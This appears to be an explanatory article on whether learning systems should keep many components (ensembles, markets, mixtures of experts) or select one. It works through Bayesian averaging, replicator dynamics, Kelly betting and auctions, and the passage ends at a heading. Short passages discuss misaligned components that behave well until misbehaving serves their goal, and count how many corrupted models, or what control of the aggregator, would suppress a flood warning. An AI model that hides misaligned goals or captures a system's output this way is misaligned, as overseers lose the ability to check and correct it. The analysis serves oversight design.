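# Keeping many components or selecting one: pluralism and winner-take-all selection in learning systems

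## What it means for a learning system to keep many components or select one

A learning system is a program that improves at a task by adjusting itself to data or feedback. Many learning systems contain several components, which are parts that could each produce an answer alone, such as rival forecasting models or specialised networks inside a larger one. Designers can keep several components and combine their outputs, or let them compete until one alone determines the output. Engineers usually choose between the two based on accuracy and cost. The choice also affects safety, because it changes how easily people can check the system's work, how much harm one bad component can do, and how hard it is to seize control of the output.

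Suppose a town has ten models that forecast the probability of rain tomorrow. It can score them on last year's weather, keep the best one and delete the rest, or it can keep all ten and publish a weighted average of their forecasts.

A line of algebra shows what averaging gains. Write $y$ for what happened (1 for rain, 0 for a dry day), $p_i$ for the forecast of model $i$, $w_i$ for its weight and $p$ for the weighted average. Then

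$$(p-y)^2=\sum_i w_i(p_i-y)^2-\sum_i w_i(p_i-p)^2$$

The left side is the squared error of the average forecast. The right side is the weighted average of the models' own squared errors, minus the spread of their forecasts. Suppose two equally weighted models give rain a probability of 0.9 and 0.5, and it rains. Their average forecast is 0.7, with a squared error of 0.09, while their own squared errors average 0.13. The better model alone would have scored 0.01. The average forecast always does at least as well as the models do on average, but it beats the best model over many days only if the models go wrong in different ways.

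In weather forecasting, combining many components often works better than relying on one. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* describes a system run by the US weather agency that combines 31 forecasts from an AI model with 31 from a physics-based one, and the combination consistently outperforms either half. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) found the largest gain in skill when it blended two physics-based systems with an AI system and weighted them by relative skill. It traced the benefit to complementary errors. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) made altered copies of AI weather models by adding random noise to their parameters. Each copy forecast worse than the original, but the mean of the copies beat the original at all but the shortest lead times. The gain was smallest for the strongest model, so very good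 models may benefit less from this method.

The discussion so far assumes that components make only honest mistakes. A component is misaligned if it pursues something other than what the system's overseer wants, where the overseer is whoever is responsible for checking and correcting the system. A good score on last year's weather is weak evidence that a component is aligned, because a misaligned one may behave well until misbehaving would serve its goal.

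### Ways of combining and ways of picking

Every system that keeps several components needs an aggregator: the rule, model or person that turns their outputs into one output.

In an ensemble, such as the town's blend of ten models, each member does the whole task and the aggregator is simple arithmetic, usually an average or a vote. Engineers train the members separately, on different data or from different random starting points, so that they don't all make the same mistakes.

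A mixture of experts divides the work among many expert networks. A learned router selects a few of them to process each input. In a large language model, the router does this for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) calls mixture of experts the dominant architecture among frontier models. Forecasters have applied the idea to models that already work on their own. *MoWE* (2025) combines several AI weather models using weights that vary by location and lead time, and the combination outperforms both the best single model and a plain average.

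In an internal market, the components are traders, programs that buy and sell contracts. A contract might pay one unit if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry, and its price serves as the system's forecast. Traders that bet well grow richer, which lets them move later prices further.

In a debate, two or more components argue for different answers or criticize each other's, and a judge, either a person or another model, reads the exchange and decides. Unlike an average, a judge can be persuaded by arguments, which can make the decision better or worse.

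Ordinary model selection is the simplest way to pick one. The engineer compares the candidates once, on data not used to train them, and keeps the one with the highest score.

In each generation of evolutionary selection, a program copies the better candidates with small random changes and discards the worse ones. If fitness depends only on quality, descendants of one candidate tend to fill the population. Frequency-dependent fitness, which varies with how common a candidate is, can prevent this when being rare raises fitness.

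Reward training, or reinforcement learning, usually starts and ends with a single network, so the competition is among the answers or behaviours that network could produce. Training raises the probability of those that earn high reward. A model that could once solve a problem in five correct ways may finish with only one, a narrowing that researchers call mode collapse.

*Pandemonium* (Selfridge, 1959), an early proposal for a pattern recogniser, keeps many components and selects one of them for each decision. Its modules work in parallel, partly because nearly independent modules are easier to modify than a tightly connected machine. In the usual illustration, each letter of the alphabet has a "demon" that shouts louder the better the image fits its letter, and a decision demon picks the loudest.

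Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986) described a whole mind as a collection of simple specialised agents. Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, traces the theory to a robot at MIT that copied structures of children's blocks, a task that no single method did well. Under Minsky's principle of non-compromise, which Nygren copies from the book in *Glossary of Terms*, an agent whose subordinates stay in conflict loses standing and other agents take over, rather than the agents averaging their differences. Singh gives a gentler reading, in which a manager treats the conflict as a cue to bring in an agent with a different point of view. In both readings, the society of agents continues after the conflict. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) presents today's teams of language-model agents as a revival of Minsky's vision.

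### Influence weights and the effective number of components

The number of components is a poor measure of plurality, because in a system of ten, nine may hardly affect the output. A better starting point is each component's influence weight, the share of the system's output that it determines. These weights sum to one. In a weighted average, they are the weights used in the average. In a market, a trader's share of the total wealth is a reasonable approximation. In a debate, one has to estimate them, for instance from how often the verdict agrees with each debater.

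The effective number of components condenses the weights into one figure:

$$N=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

One divided by the sum of the squared weights gives the effective number of components. With $n$ equal weights it is exactly $n$, and with all the weight on one component it is 1. For weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38. The effective number is then about 2.6, so the system is a little less plural than one with three equal components. If one of ten models has a weight of 0.91 and the others have 0.01 each, the effective number is about 1.2. The sum of squares is the chance that two random draws, made in proportion to the weights, land on the same component. Political scientists use the same formula to count the parties in a parliament.

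Persistent pluralism is a design or outcome in which several different components keep substantial influence weights as learning continues. Winner-take-all selection is a process that moves nearly all influence to one component or solution. In pluralism, the components must differ because ten identical copies with equal weights have an effective number of ten but behave like one model.

In a system with a router, the effective number of components also depends on whether it is measured on one input or across many. If a router sends each input to one of eight experts and uses all eight equally often, the effective number is 1 on any given input and 8 across all inputs. The per-input number is the relevant one for an overseer who wants a second opinion on a particular answer.

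There is dispute over how often pluralism persists without special protection. *Polyphonic Intelligence* (Shaw, 2026) argues that most existing methods treat variety as temporary. On this view, alternatives in reinforcement learning are expected to disappear as a stable solution forms, and the weights in ensembles and in Bayesian model averaging (which reweights models by how well they explain the data) drift towards one dominant member. This concern is reasonable for weights that follow accumulated evidence, but it does not apply to ensembles with fixed equal weights, which keep the variety they were built with.

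Shaw proposes to put lower and upper bounds on the weights so that no component vanishes or takes over. In one small demonstration, four inference processes worked on a problem with two good explanations, and both survived. In another, a paddle tracked a ball that suddenly reversed direction, and the weights shifted smoothly without collapsing. The bounds guarantee much of this, and Shaw offers the examples as proofs of principle rather than tests of performance.

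A ceiling on the weights is a stronger bound than a floor. If each of ten components has a floor of 0.02, one of them can still reach 0.82, which leaves an effective number of about 1.5. If no weight may exceed $c$, the sum of the squared weights cannot exceed $c$ either, so the effective number is at least $1/c$. A ceiling of 0.25 therefore guarantees an effective number of at least four.

### Where plurality can exist

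A system can be plural while it trains, while it runs, or only in the sense that it belongs to a varied population of deployed systems. Being plural in one of these ways does not make it plural in the others.

| Example | During training | When it runs | Across deployed systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search that ships its best candidate | Many candidates | One | One, if everybody uses it |
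| Ten rain models in a weighted blend | Ten models | Ten models | One, if every town buys the same blend |
| Mixture of experts released as a single model | Many experts under one training objective | A few experts for each token | One, if everybody uses it |
| Five companies that each sell a different single model | One in each company | One in each product | Five |

Whether a mixture of experts keeps many components is disputed. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that it does not count as "many" in the sense that matters. Its experts train together to reduce one overall error and share much of the same network, so on this argument they also share blind spots. They also divide the work without checking one another. The argument is plausible, but it rests on how engineers build these models, and only inspecting trained experts can show how alike they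 turn out.

A similar dispute concerns single models that reason at length before they answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared the written reasoning of such models with that of ordinary ones on 8,262 problems, using a language model to label the text. After correcting for length, the share of traces in which the model posed and answered its own questions was about 34 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, than for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same base. The share with shifts in perspective was about 21 points higher. This conversational behaviour also increased when the researchers trained small models with rewards only for accuracy and correct formatting, so training that settles on one network can still add variety to what that network does on each run.

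*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) treats the "microsocieties" inside reasoning models as closely related to teams of separate agents. Singer and Garzino Demo would object that a model's internal critics draw on the same training data as the answer they criticise, so they will usually share its gaps. The objection seems right for oversight, because although the voices that Kim and colleagues describe may well improve the reasoning, nobody can remove one, retrain it or give it to a different owner.

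Across deployed systems, the danger is a monoculture, in which everyone relies on the same model and fails at the same time. Singer and Garzino Demo compare it to the 2008 financial crisis, which nearly all the major economic models missed because they shared assumptions. They blame benchmarks in part, because leaderboards rank single models and so companies compete to build the next top one. But the rival flagship models they list come from seven developers and are already a plural population. How much protection that gives depends on correlated errors, which occur when several models make mistakes on the same inputs more often than they would if their errors were independent. A panel's number of effective votes is the number of independent voters that would be as informative as its correlated ones, and it can be far smaller than the actual number of voters.

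### Oversight, damage and capture as measurements

"Safer" is too vague to test, but each of the safety concerns translates into something an experimenter can count.

Oversight can be measured by how often an overseer detects or corrects an error. An experimenter can plant a known number of errors in the system's output, then count how many the overseer notices and how many end up fixed. The experimenter should also count false alarms. Ten rain models disagree a little on most days, and a duty forecaster who investigates every disagreement will have no time left for the serious ones. Looking for disagreement also won't reveal a storm that all ten models miss.

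Damage is how much the output worsens when one component is misaligned. In a weighted average, if a component of weight $w$ shifts its forecast by $d$, the output shifts by $wd$. Suppose all ten models would honestly forecast 0.8, but one reports 0 instead. An equal blend falls to 0.72. If the town picked one model at random, it would have a nine in ten chance of publishing 0.8 and a one in ten chance of publishing 0. Both methods lower the forecast by 0.08 on average, but selection concentrates the damage in one large, unlikely error. However, the town does not pick at random. A misaligned model with the best past scores is certain to be selected, and it also gets extra weight in any blend that rewards past skill. The arithmetic also assumes that the other nine models do not react, which is false in a debate, where one component can mislead the others or the judge.

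Capture means that one party, inside or outside the system, gains lasting control over the system's output against the overseer's wishes. How hard this is depends on what that party must control. Suppose the town issues a flood warning whenever the forecast reaches 0.6, and somebody wants to suppress the warning on a day when uncorrupted models forecast 0.8. If the system selects a single model, that person must corrupt only that one. With the equal blend, two corrupted models reporting 0 lower the forecast only to 0.64, but three lower it to 0.56, so the person needs three. If the models voted on the warning by simple majority, and a tie meant no warning, the person would need five. These counts assume that the aggregator is secure. Anyone who can edit the table of weights, or who controls the router or the judge, can suppress the warning without corrupting any models.

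## Theory: when competition leaves one survivor and when several survive

Influence weights usually change as a system learns. In many systems they follow a single rule, which raises the weight of a component that did better than average and lowers the weight of one that did worse:

$$w_i'=\frac{w_i f_i}{\bar f},\qquad \bar f=\sum_j w_j f_j$$

Here $w_i$ is the old weight of component $i$, $w_i'$ is its new weight, $f_i$ is its fitness in the latest round, and $\bar f$ is the weighted mean fitness. Dividing by the mean keeps the sum of the weights at one. It scales every weight equally, so each round multiplies the ratio of two weights by the ratio of their fitnesses. A small, steady advantage therefore compounds, which is why competition often ends with a single winner.

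### One rule in four fields

Suppose three forecasters always give rain probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, respectively, and each starts with a weight of one third. Let a forecaster's fitness be the probability it gave to the weather that occurred. On a rainy day the mean fitness is 0.6, and the weights become 0.389, 0.333 and 0.278. On a dry day the fitnesses are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the weights become 0.25, 0.333 and 0.417.

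This calculation is Bayes' rule. The old weight is the prior probability that a forecaster's model is true, the fitness is the probability of the evidence under that model, and the new weight is the posterior probability.

In evolutionary theory, the same formula is the discrete replicator equation. The weight is a variant's share of the population, and the fitness is its rate of reproduction. Harper (2010), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, matched this equation term by term with Bayes' rule and found one difference. The probability of the evidence under a hypothesis does not depend on the other hypotheses' weights, but a variant's fitness may depend on the whole population. That dependence can let several variants coexist.

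Computer scientists use a family of algorithms called multiplicative weights. After each round, these algorithms multiply each component's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the component's loss and $\eta$ is a learning rate, and then rescale the weights. If $\eta$ is 1 and the loss is the log loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the component gave to what happened, the multiplier is $p$ and the update is again Bayes' rule. With a smaller $\eta$, the weights change more slowly, but the same component eventually ends up with nearly all the weight.

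The fourth version is a betting market. A Kelly bettor chooses its stake to maximise the expected logarithm of its wealth, which gives the fastest long-run growth. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proved that when all traders bet this way, the market price equals the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs. If the three forecasters are traders with equal wealth, a contract that pays 1 if it rains costs 0.6. The 0.7 trader stakes a quarter of its wealth on rain, the 0.5 trader stakes a sixth of its wealth against it, and the 0.6 trader doesn't bet. If it rains, their shares of the total wealth become 0.389, 0.278 and 0.333, the same numbers that Bayes' rule gave.

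A market can therefore learn even if no trader does. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly bettors, each with a fixed, random belief about the probability of an event. After the event had occurred in 10 of 15 rounds, traders who put the probability near two thirds held the most wealth, and the distribution of wealth across beliefs closely matched the posterior of a Bayesian with a uniform prior. In such a market, the effective number of traders falls from 100 to roughly 40 after 15 rounds and to roughly 14 after 150. The decline is slow because many traders hold nearly the same belief.

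### How fast the leader pulls away

Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7. On a rainy day the weight of the 0.7 forecaster relative to the 0.6 forecaster rises by a factor of 0.7/0.6, and on a dry day it changes by a factor of 0.3/0.4. The expected change in the logarithm of the ratio is

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.6}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.4}\approx 0.0216$$

After 100 rounds the expected logarithm of the odds is 2.16, so the typical odds are about 9 to 1, and after 300 rounds they are about 650 to 1. The 0.5 forecaster falls behind almost four times as fast. In a typical run, the effective number of components drops from 3 to about 1.2 after 100 rounds and is barely above 1 after 300.

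Luck matters a good deal in the early rounds. After 100 days, the 0.6 forecaster is still ahead in about one run in six, because so many of those days were dry. After 300 days, it is still ahead in about one run in thirty. A system that deletes components that are behind early on will sometimes delete the best one.

The figure of 0.0216 is the relative entropy of the 0.6 forecast, a standard measure of how far a forecast is from the truth. If the true probability is $q$ and the forecast is $p$, it is

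$$D(q,p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

Relative entropy is zero only when the forecast is exactly right. In the long run, the logarithm of the ratio between two weights grows each round by the difference between the two forecasts' relative entropies. Any difference eventually produces a single winner, and a larger difference produces one sooner.

### When every candidate is wrong

The discussion so far has assumed that one forecaster is exactly right, which is rare in practice. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) gives conditions under which the weights still concentrate on the forecasters closest to the truth, even when none is exactly right and the observations depend on one another.

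Concentrating on the closest model can waste information. Bayesian model averaging sets the models' weights by Bayes' rule. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, argued that this is "soft model selection". The method assumes that exactly one model generated all the data, and it spreads the weight only while there is too little data to identify that model.

Minka's example has three overlapping circles on a plane, and a point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of them. Each candidate model uses one circle. An equal vote among the three models classifies every point correctly. Bayesian averaging shifts its weight to the model that fits slightly better, so its accuracy falls as the data accumulate. According to Minka, the same happens even if two models have error rates of 20% and 19.99%.

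Stacking is an alternative that scores the mixture instead of its members. It fits each model with one data point left out, records how well the model predicts that point, and repeats this for every point. It then chooses the weights that give the combined prediction the best score.

An example with two forecasters shows why Bayesian averaging and stacking disagree. Suppose one always gives a 0.3 chance of rain, the other always gives 0.8, and the true chance is 0.6. The 0.8 forecast has the lower relative entropy, so Bayesian averaging eventually puts nearly all its weight on that forecaster. With enough data, stacking gives the two forecasters weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and the mixture forecasts 0.6.

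The two methods average different quantities. On a rainy day, the probability that the 0.3 forecaster gave the outcome is 0.375 times the 0.8 forecaster's. On a dry day, it is 3.5 times as large. The average of this ratio is 1.625, and because that is above 1, moving a little weight from the 0.8 forecaster to the 0.3 forecaster improves the mixture. The average logarithm of the ratio is about −0.087, and because that is below 0, Bayesian averaging eliminates the 0.3 forecaster, even though keeping some weight on it would improve the mixture.

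Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, compared Bayesian averaging with stacking on data drawn from a bell curve centred on 3.4. The eight candidates were bell curves of the same width centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8, and no mixture of them could match the true curve exactly. Bayesian averaging settled on the curve centred on 3, while stacking kept a combination and predicted new data better at all but the smallest sample sizes.

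Yao and colleagues then added copies of the curve centred on 4. With 15 observations, each copy drew more weight towards that curve under Bayesian averaging and made the predictions worse, while stacking hardly changed. Bayesian averaging is therefore easier to capture, because somebody who can submit many copies of a favoured model gains influence if every submission starts with the same weight. The advantage is temporary if a better model is present, because evidence eventually outweighs any fixed number of copies.

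Stacking is not designed to keep a variety of candidates. In a regression test where one candidate included all the right variables, stacking gave it nearly all the weight once there was enough data. Stacking was unstable in very small samples, and Yao and colleagues found that their fast method for estimating the held-out scores was unreliable with fewer than about five observations per parameter.

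### Which traders survive in a market

Economists have long argued that markets select for accuracy. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) trace the idea to mid-century arguments that competition removes firms that fail to maximise profit. In the 1960s, Paul Cootner and Eugene Fama extended it to financial markets, arguing that traders who forecast well grow richer and that their wealth pulls prices towards true values. Blume and Easley named this the market selection hypothesis.

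The hypothesis holds only under certain conditions, which *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010) summarises. Markets must be complete, meaning that traders can trade contracts covering every possible outcome. Traders must have the same discount factor, a number below 1 that measures how much they value consumption in the next period compared with consumption now. Total consumption must also stay within bounds.

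Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, combine accuracy and patience in a survival index:

$$s_i=\ln\beta_i-D_i$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the trader's discount factor and $D_i$ is the relative entropy of its beliefs. In a complete market, any trader whose index is below the highest one vanishes. A more patient trader can therefore outlast a more accurate one. If the true chance of rain is 0.7, a trader who believes 0.6 and has a discount factor of 0.98 has an index of about −0.042. A trader who knows the true chance but has a discount factor of 0.95 has an index of about −0.051. The trader with the correct belief vanishes, and the price settles at 0.6.

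Two traders can also tie, but even then they are rarely both influential at the same time. If the true chance is 0.5 and two equally patient Kelly bettors believe 0.4 and 0.6, the logarithm of their wealth ratio moves up or down by about 0.41 each round with equal probability. It has no tendency to return to zero, so its typical distance from zero keeps growing. After 10,000 rounds, there is about a 96% chance that one trader has more than nine times the other's wealth. Blume and Easley show that prices in such markets never settle. When there are more than three possible outcomes, a tied trader whose beliefs lie strictly inside the range spanned by the other tied traders' beliefs sees their share of wealth shrink to zero.

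When markets are incomplete, the most accurate trader may lose. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found that attitudes to risk can then affect survival, whereas in complete markets only beliefs and discount factors matter. In one of their examples, an overoptimistic trader saves too much and comes to dominate. Engineers who build an internal market can prevent these failures by offering a contract on every outcome and imposing the same saving rule on every trader, but this makes a single survivor more likely.

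### How cautious betting keeps several traders alive

Many bettors stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount because the full amount makes their wealth swing too much. Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that a trader with belief $p$ who stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of the Kelly amount behaves like a full Kelly bettor whose belief has moved partway toward the market price $p_m$, to $\lambda p+(1-\lambda)p_m$.

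If all traders use the same small $\lambda$, a trader's expected log growth is approximately

$$\lambda\,\frac{(p_i-p_m)(q-p_m)}{p_m(1-p_m)}$$

where $q$ is the true probability. A trader gains when its belief and the truth lie on the same side of the price. Suppose again that two traders believe 0.3 and 0.8 and the truth is 0.6. If the 0.8 trader has nearly all the wealth, the price is close to 0.8, which is too high, and the 0.3 trader gains by betting against it. If the 0.3 trader has nearly all the wealth, the price is too low and the 0.8 trader gains. Whichever trader is nearly extinct tends to recover.

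In *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Kets, Pennock and colleagues simulated this market for 100,000 rounds at a time. With full Kelly betting, only the 0.8 trader survived and the price settled at 0.8. When both traders staked a hundredth of the Kelly amount, both survived and the average price was 0.6. Very risk-averse traders produced the same result. Kets and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that the price approaches the true probability as bets shrink.

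Both traders can survive without making tiny bets. In this example, the 0.3 trader can recover from near extinction as long as both stake less than about 85% of the Kelly amount. But Kets and colleagues proved that when the truth lies below both beliefs or above both, only the trader whose belief is closer to the truth survives, however little the two stake.

*The Wisdom of the Crowd in Dynamic Economies* (Dindo and Massari, 2019) studies traders who blend a fixed personal opinion with a market consensus. In one simulation, the true probability was 0.5 and the two traders' opinions were 0.4 and 0.7. When both traders gave their own opinion a weight of 0.2, both survived and the consensus was more accurate than either opinion. When the trader whose opinion was 0.7 gave it a weight of 0.9, that trader did not survive.

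When the 0.4 trader ignored the consensus and the 0.7 trader relied on it heavily, both survived, but the consensus was no more accurate than the 0.4 trader. Dindo and Massari proved that the consensus can beat the best personal opinion only if some mixture of the opinions is better than every single one and at least one trader learns from the consensus. They also proved that the consensus approaches the truth as traders with opinions on both sides of the truth rely on it more and more. This improvement can take a long time, because little money moves between traders who nearly agree.

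### Survival among traders that learn

The traders considered so far have fixed opinions, but components of a learning system usually adapt. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares two kinds of adaptive trader. A Bayesian trader starts with a list of possible models and updates their probabilities. A no-regret trader makes no assumption about how outcomes arise. Its regret is how much more it loses than the best fixed strategy chosen in hindsight, and its algorithm guarantees that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

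Easley and colleagues proved that low average regret is not enough for a trader to survive, because its total regret must stay within a constant of every rival's. A Bayesian whose finite list of models includes the true one has constant expected regret. A good no-regret algorithm has regret that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but against such a Bayesian its share of wealth still shrinks toward zero. For example, if its regret exceeds the Bayesian's by half that logarithm, its relative wealth shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, a hundredfold decline after 10,000 rounds.

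The result reverses if the Bayesian makes even a small persistent mistake. If the true model is missing from its list, the Bayesian's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the no-regret trader drives the Bayesian out. Small random errors in each update have the same effect. Neither kind of learner is safer to keep in general, and a designer who deletes one after a contest in a stable environment may need it when conditions change.

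Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7 for 1,000 days and then falls to 0.6. At the time of the change, the expected odds in favour of the 0.7 forecaster over the 0.6 forecaster are more than a billion to 1. Under plain Bayesian updating, the 0.6 forecaster needs about another 960 days to reach equal weight. It would need only about 200 days if a rule had kept its weight from falling below 0.01.

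Easley and colleagues proposed an update that prevents small weights from disappearing. Its regret stays constant in a stable environment and grows only logarithmically when the true distribution moves to another model on the list. Mutation is a similar safeguard in evolution because it keeps turning some copies of common variants into rarer ones. Akyıldız (2017), in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, showed that the replicator equation with mutation matches Bayesian prediction in a hidden Markov model, where the true state can change between rounds. Shaw's proposed lower bounds on weights serve much the same purpose.

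### Separate weights for separate contexts

Several components can keep substantial influence if each is best at something and the system can tell when to use each one. Suppose there are two equally common contexts, summer and winter. Expert 1 gives the true outcome a probability of 0.9 in summer and 0.4 in winter, and expert 2 gives it 0.3 in summer and 0.8 in winter. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, so a score closer to zero is better.

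| Way of using the experts | Average log score |
|---|---|
| Expert 2 alone | −0.714 |
| Expert 1 alone | −0.511 |
| Best fixed mixture (0.75 on expert 1) | −0.490 |
| Perfect routing by season | −0.164 |

With a single set of weights, the multiplicative update ends up giving expert 1 nearly all the weight all year. Stacking keeps both experts but gains little, because it uses the same mixture in both seasons. With separate weights for each season, the weight of expert 1 relative to expert 2 triples every summer day, and the weight of expert 2 relative to expert 1 doubles every winter day. Each season still has a single winner, so the effective number of experts is close to 1 on any given day and 2 over the year.

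If the router chooses the wrong expert equally often in both seasons, it does better than expert 1 alone only if it is wrong on fewer than about 39% of days. A router trained alongside its experts may also start sending everything to one of them, which designers of mixtures of experts try to prevent by balancing the load across experts.

### When being common lowers fitness

Frequency-dependent fitness can preserve variety even in a single context. Suppose an evolutionary search contains three variants, each solving a different kind of problem, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1 units per generation. If every copy receives the full reward for its kind, however many copies there are, the best variant grows 1.5 times as fast as the next best. If the two start in equal numbers, the best outnumbers the other by more than 3,000 to 1 after 20 generations.

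Now suppose the copies that solve the same kind of problem split its payoff, a technique called fitness sharing. If variant $i$ makes up a share $x_i$ of the population and its kind of problem pays $R_i$, the fitness of each copy is proportional to $R_i/x_i$. The replicator equation then gives

$$x_i'=\frac{x_i\,(R_i/x_i)}{\sum_j R_j}=\frac{R_i}{6}$$

The shares become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 after one generation, whatever they were before, as long as every variant was present. At these shares every copy receives the same amount, so the shares stop changing. The effective number of variants is about 2.6.

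The mixture is also stable. In Harper's account, a population is evolutionarily stable if its members would earn more on average in any slightly different population than that population's own members do. With fitness sharing, the average payoff in any population that contains all three variants is 6. A group with the variants in the proportions 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 would average more than 6 in every such population except one with those same proportions. After any disturbance that leaves all three variants alive, their shares return to these proportions.

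The cautious traders in the market of Kets and colleagues coexist for a related reason. When one trader has little wealth, its rival pushes the price too far. Frequency dependence can also reduce variety. If components that are used more also receive more training, popularity raises fitness and the leader's advantage grows even faster.

Fitness sharing protects any variant that gets a reward few others get, even if its behavior isn't useful. If a flaw in the scoring rewards a harmful trick, sharing keeps some components that use the trick in the population. A designer who wants useful variety still has to check what the protected components do.

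### Random drift

The replicator equation describes a population so large that chance averages out. In a finite population, a variant can disappear even if it is as good as the others, because the variants' shares can change just by chance in which individuals reproduce. This is called random drift.

Suppose a population has 50 copies of variant A and 50 of variant B, and both variants are equally fit. To make the next generation, a program draws a parent at random 100 times. Variant A might end up with 54 copies. The following generation starts from 54, and nothing pulls the number back to 50. Eventually one variant has all 100 copies, and without mutation the other never returns. This takes about 140 generations on average, and about ten times as long in a population ten times as large. Each variant's chance of surviving equals its starting share.

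Drift also affects selection. In a small population, a variant with a slight advantage often disappears before its advantage can compound. Fitness sharing counteracts drift by raising the fitness of a variant that becomes rare, but it cannot restore one that has no copies left. With shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 and 12 copies in total, the rarest variant has about an 11% chance of leaving no descendants in the next generation. With 100 copies, the chance is about one in 80 million.

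### What selection buys

Moving weight to the winner brings a strong guarantee. Let $L$ be the total log loss of a market of Kelly bettors and $L_i$ the total log loss of trader $i$, who starts with a share $w_i$ of the wealth. After any number of rounds, that trader's share is $w_i e^{L-L_i}$. No share can exceed 1, so

$$L\le L_i+\ln\frac{1}{w_i}$$

Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that this holds for every trader and every sequence of outcomes, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. With ten equal traders, the market's total loss is never more than 2.3 above that of the best trader, however many rounds it runs. With a million equal traders, the limit is 13.8. A system can therefore start with a huge number of candidates while losing little accuracy. It can later stop running those whose weight has become negligible, which saves computation, but then it can no longer fall back on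 them.

A fixed average has no such guarantee. When the true chance of rain is 0.7, the equal average of the 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 forecasters always predicts 0.6. Over 1,000 rounds, its expected loss is about 21.6 higher than that of the 0.7 forecaster. Under the multiplicative update, the difference cannot exceed 1.1.

The comparison reverses when the errors lie on opposite sides of the truth. Suppose the forecasts are 0.3 and 0.8 and the true chance is 0.6. An equal blend gives 0.55, and its expected loss exceeds that of a perfect forecast by about 0.005 per round. Selection settles on 0.8, for which the excess is about 0.105, roughly twenty times as large. The guarantee still holds, but it only ensures a result close to that of the best single component, which forecasts poorly here.

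## Theory: auctions, rival advisers and debate

In the averages and markets described so far, a component gains influence by forecasting well. Components that act, advise or argue may also pursue goals of their own. Designers can still get useful work from them if they arrange the rewards carefully. They can auction the right to act, let rival advisers compete to influence one user, or have two components argue before a judge. Theorems support all three designs, but they rely on assumptions about collusion, skill and judgement that may not hold in practice.

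### How an auction passes credit backward

Suppose a robot has to fetch a parcel from the next room. One component opens the door, another crosses the room, and a third lifts the parcel, which earns a reward of 10. If the third component received the whole reward, the other two would gain nothing by doing their part.

In the 1980s John Holland proposed the bucket brigade, an algorithm whose components are simple rules, each with a condition and an action. When several rules match the situation, each bids an amount based on its wealth. The highest bidders act, and they pay the rules that created the opportunity by acting in the previous step. Rules that run out of money are replaced by new ones.

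The table shows the robot in four episodes, with invented bids and one winning component per step. The component that opens the door pays the system, the component that crosses the room pays the one that opened the door, and the component that lifts the parcel pays the one that crossed the room.

| Episode | Bid to open | Bid to cross | Bid to lift | Profit from opening | Profit from crossing | Profit from lifting |
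|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first episode the lifting component makes a profit of 7. Rivals with the same skill can bid more and still profit, so they push the winning bid for lifting up to 9. Most of the profit then goes to the component that crosses the room, until rivals bid up the price of crossing and then the price of opening the door. The reward arrives only at the end of an episode, but by the fourth episode it has raised the price of the first action. A component that jammed the door would lose money, because the next bidder would pay nothing for the right to act in front of a jammed door.

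Holland's version had loopholes, and *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, by Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, describes their history. The system could create money from nothing, and the resulting inflation made a component's wealth a poor measure of its usefulness. In 1987 Jürgen Schmidhuber added credit conservation, under which every unit one component gains must come from another, apart from outside rewards and consumption. But components could still take money from each other and use it in ways that did not help the system. In the 1990s Eric Baum's Hayek machine enforced property rights to prevent this. One component at a time owns the world, collects any reward, and then sells the world to the highest bidder.

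The Hayek machine learned to solve complex block-stacking puzzles, but its success was hard to repeat. Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a later version, had to tune several settings by hand, and found that it usually stalled at stacks of five blocks. When they installed five components already known to solve any such puzzle, the system built stacks of 30 blocks within 1,000 attempts. It progressed much more slowly once they let it create new components, probably because these kept winning the auctions.

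It did better in a small maze where two places looked identical and the system needed one bit of memory to tell them apart. The population grew to 1,000 components or more, then shrank to eight, each of which handled a different situation. Auctions of this kind select one winner per situation, so several components survive if they are useful in different situations.

### What the second-price auction guarantees

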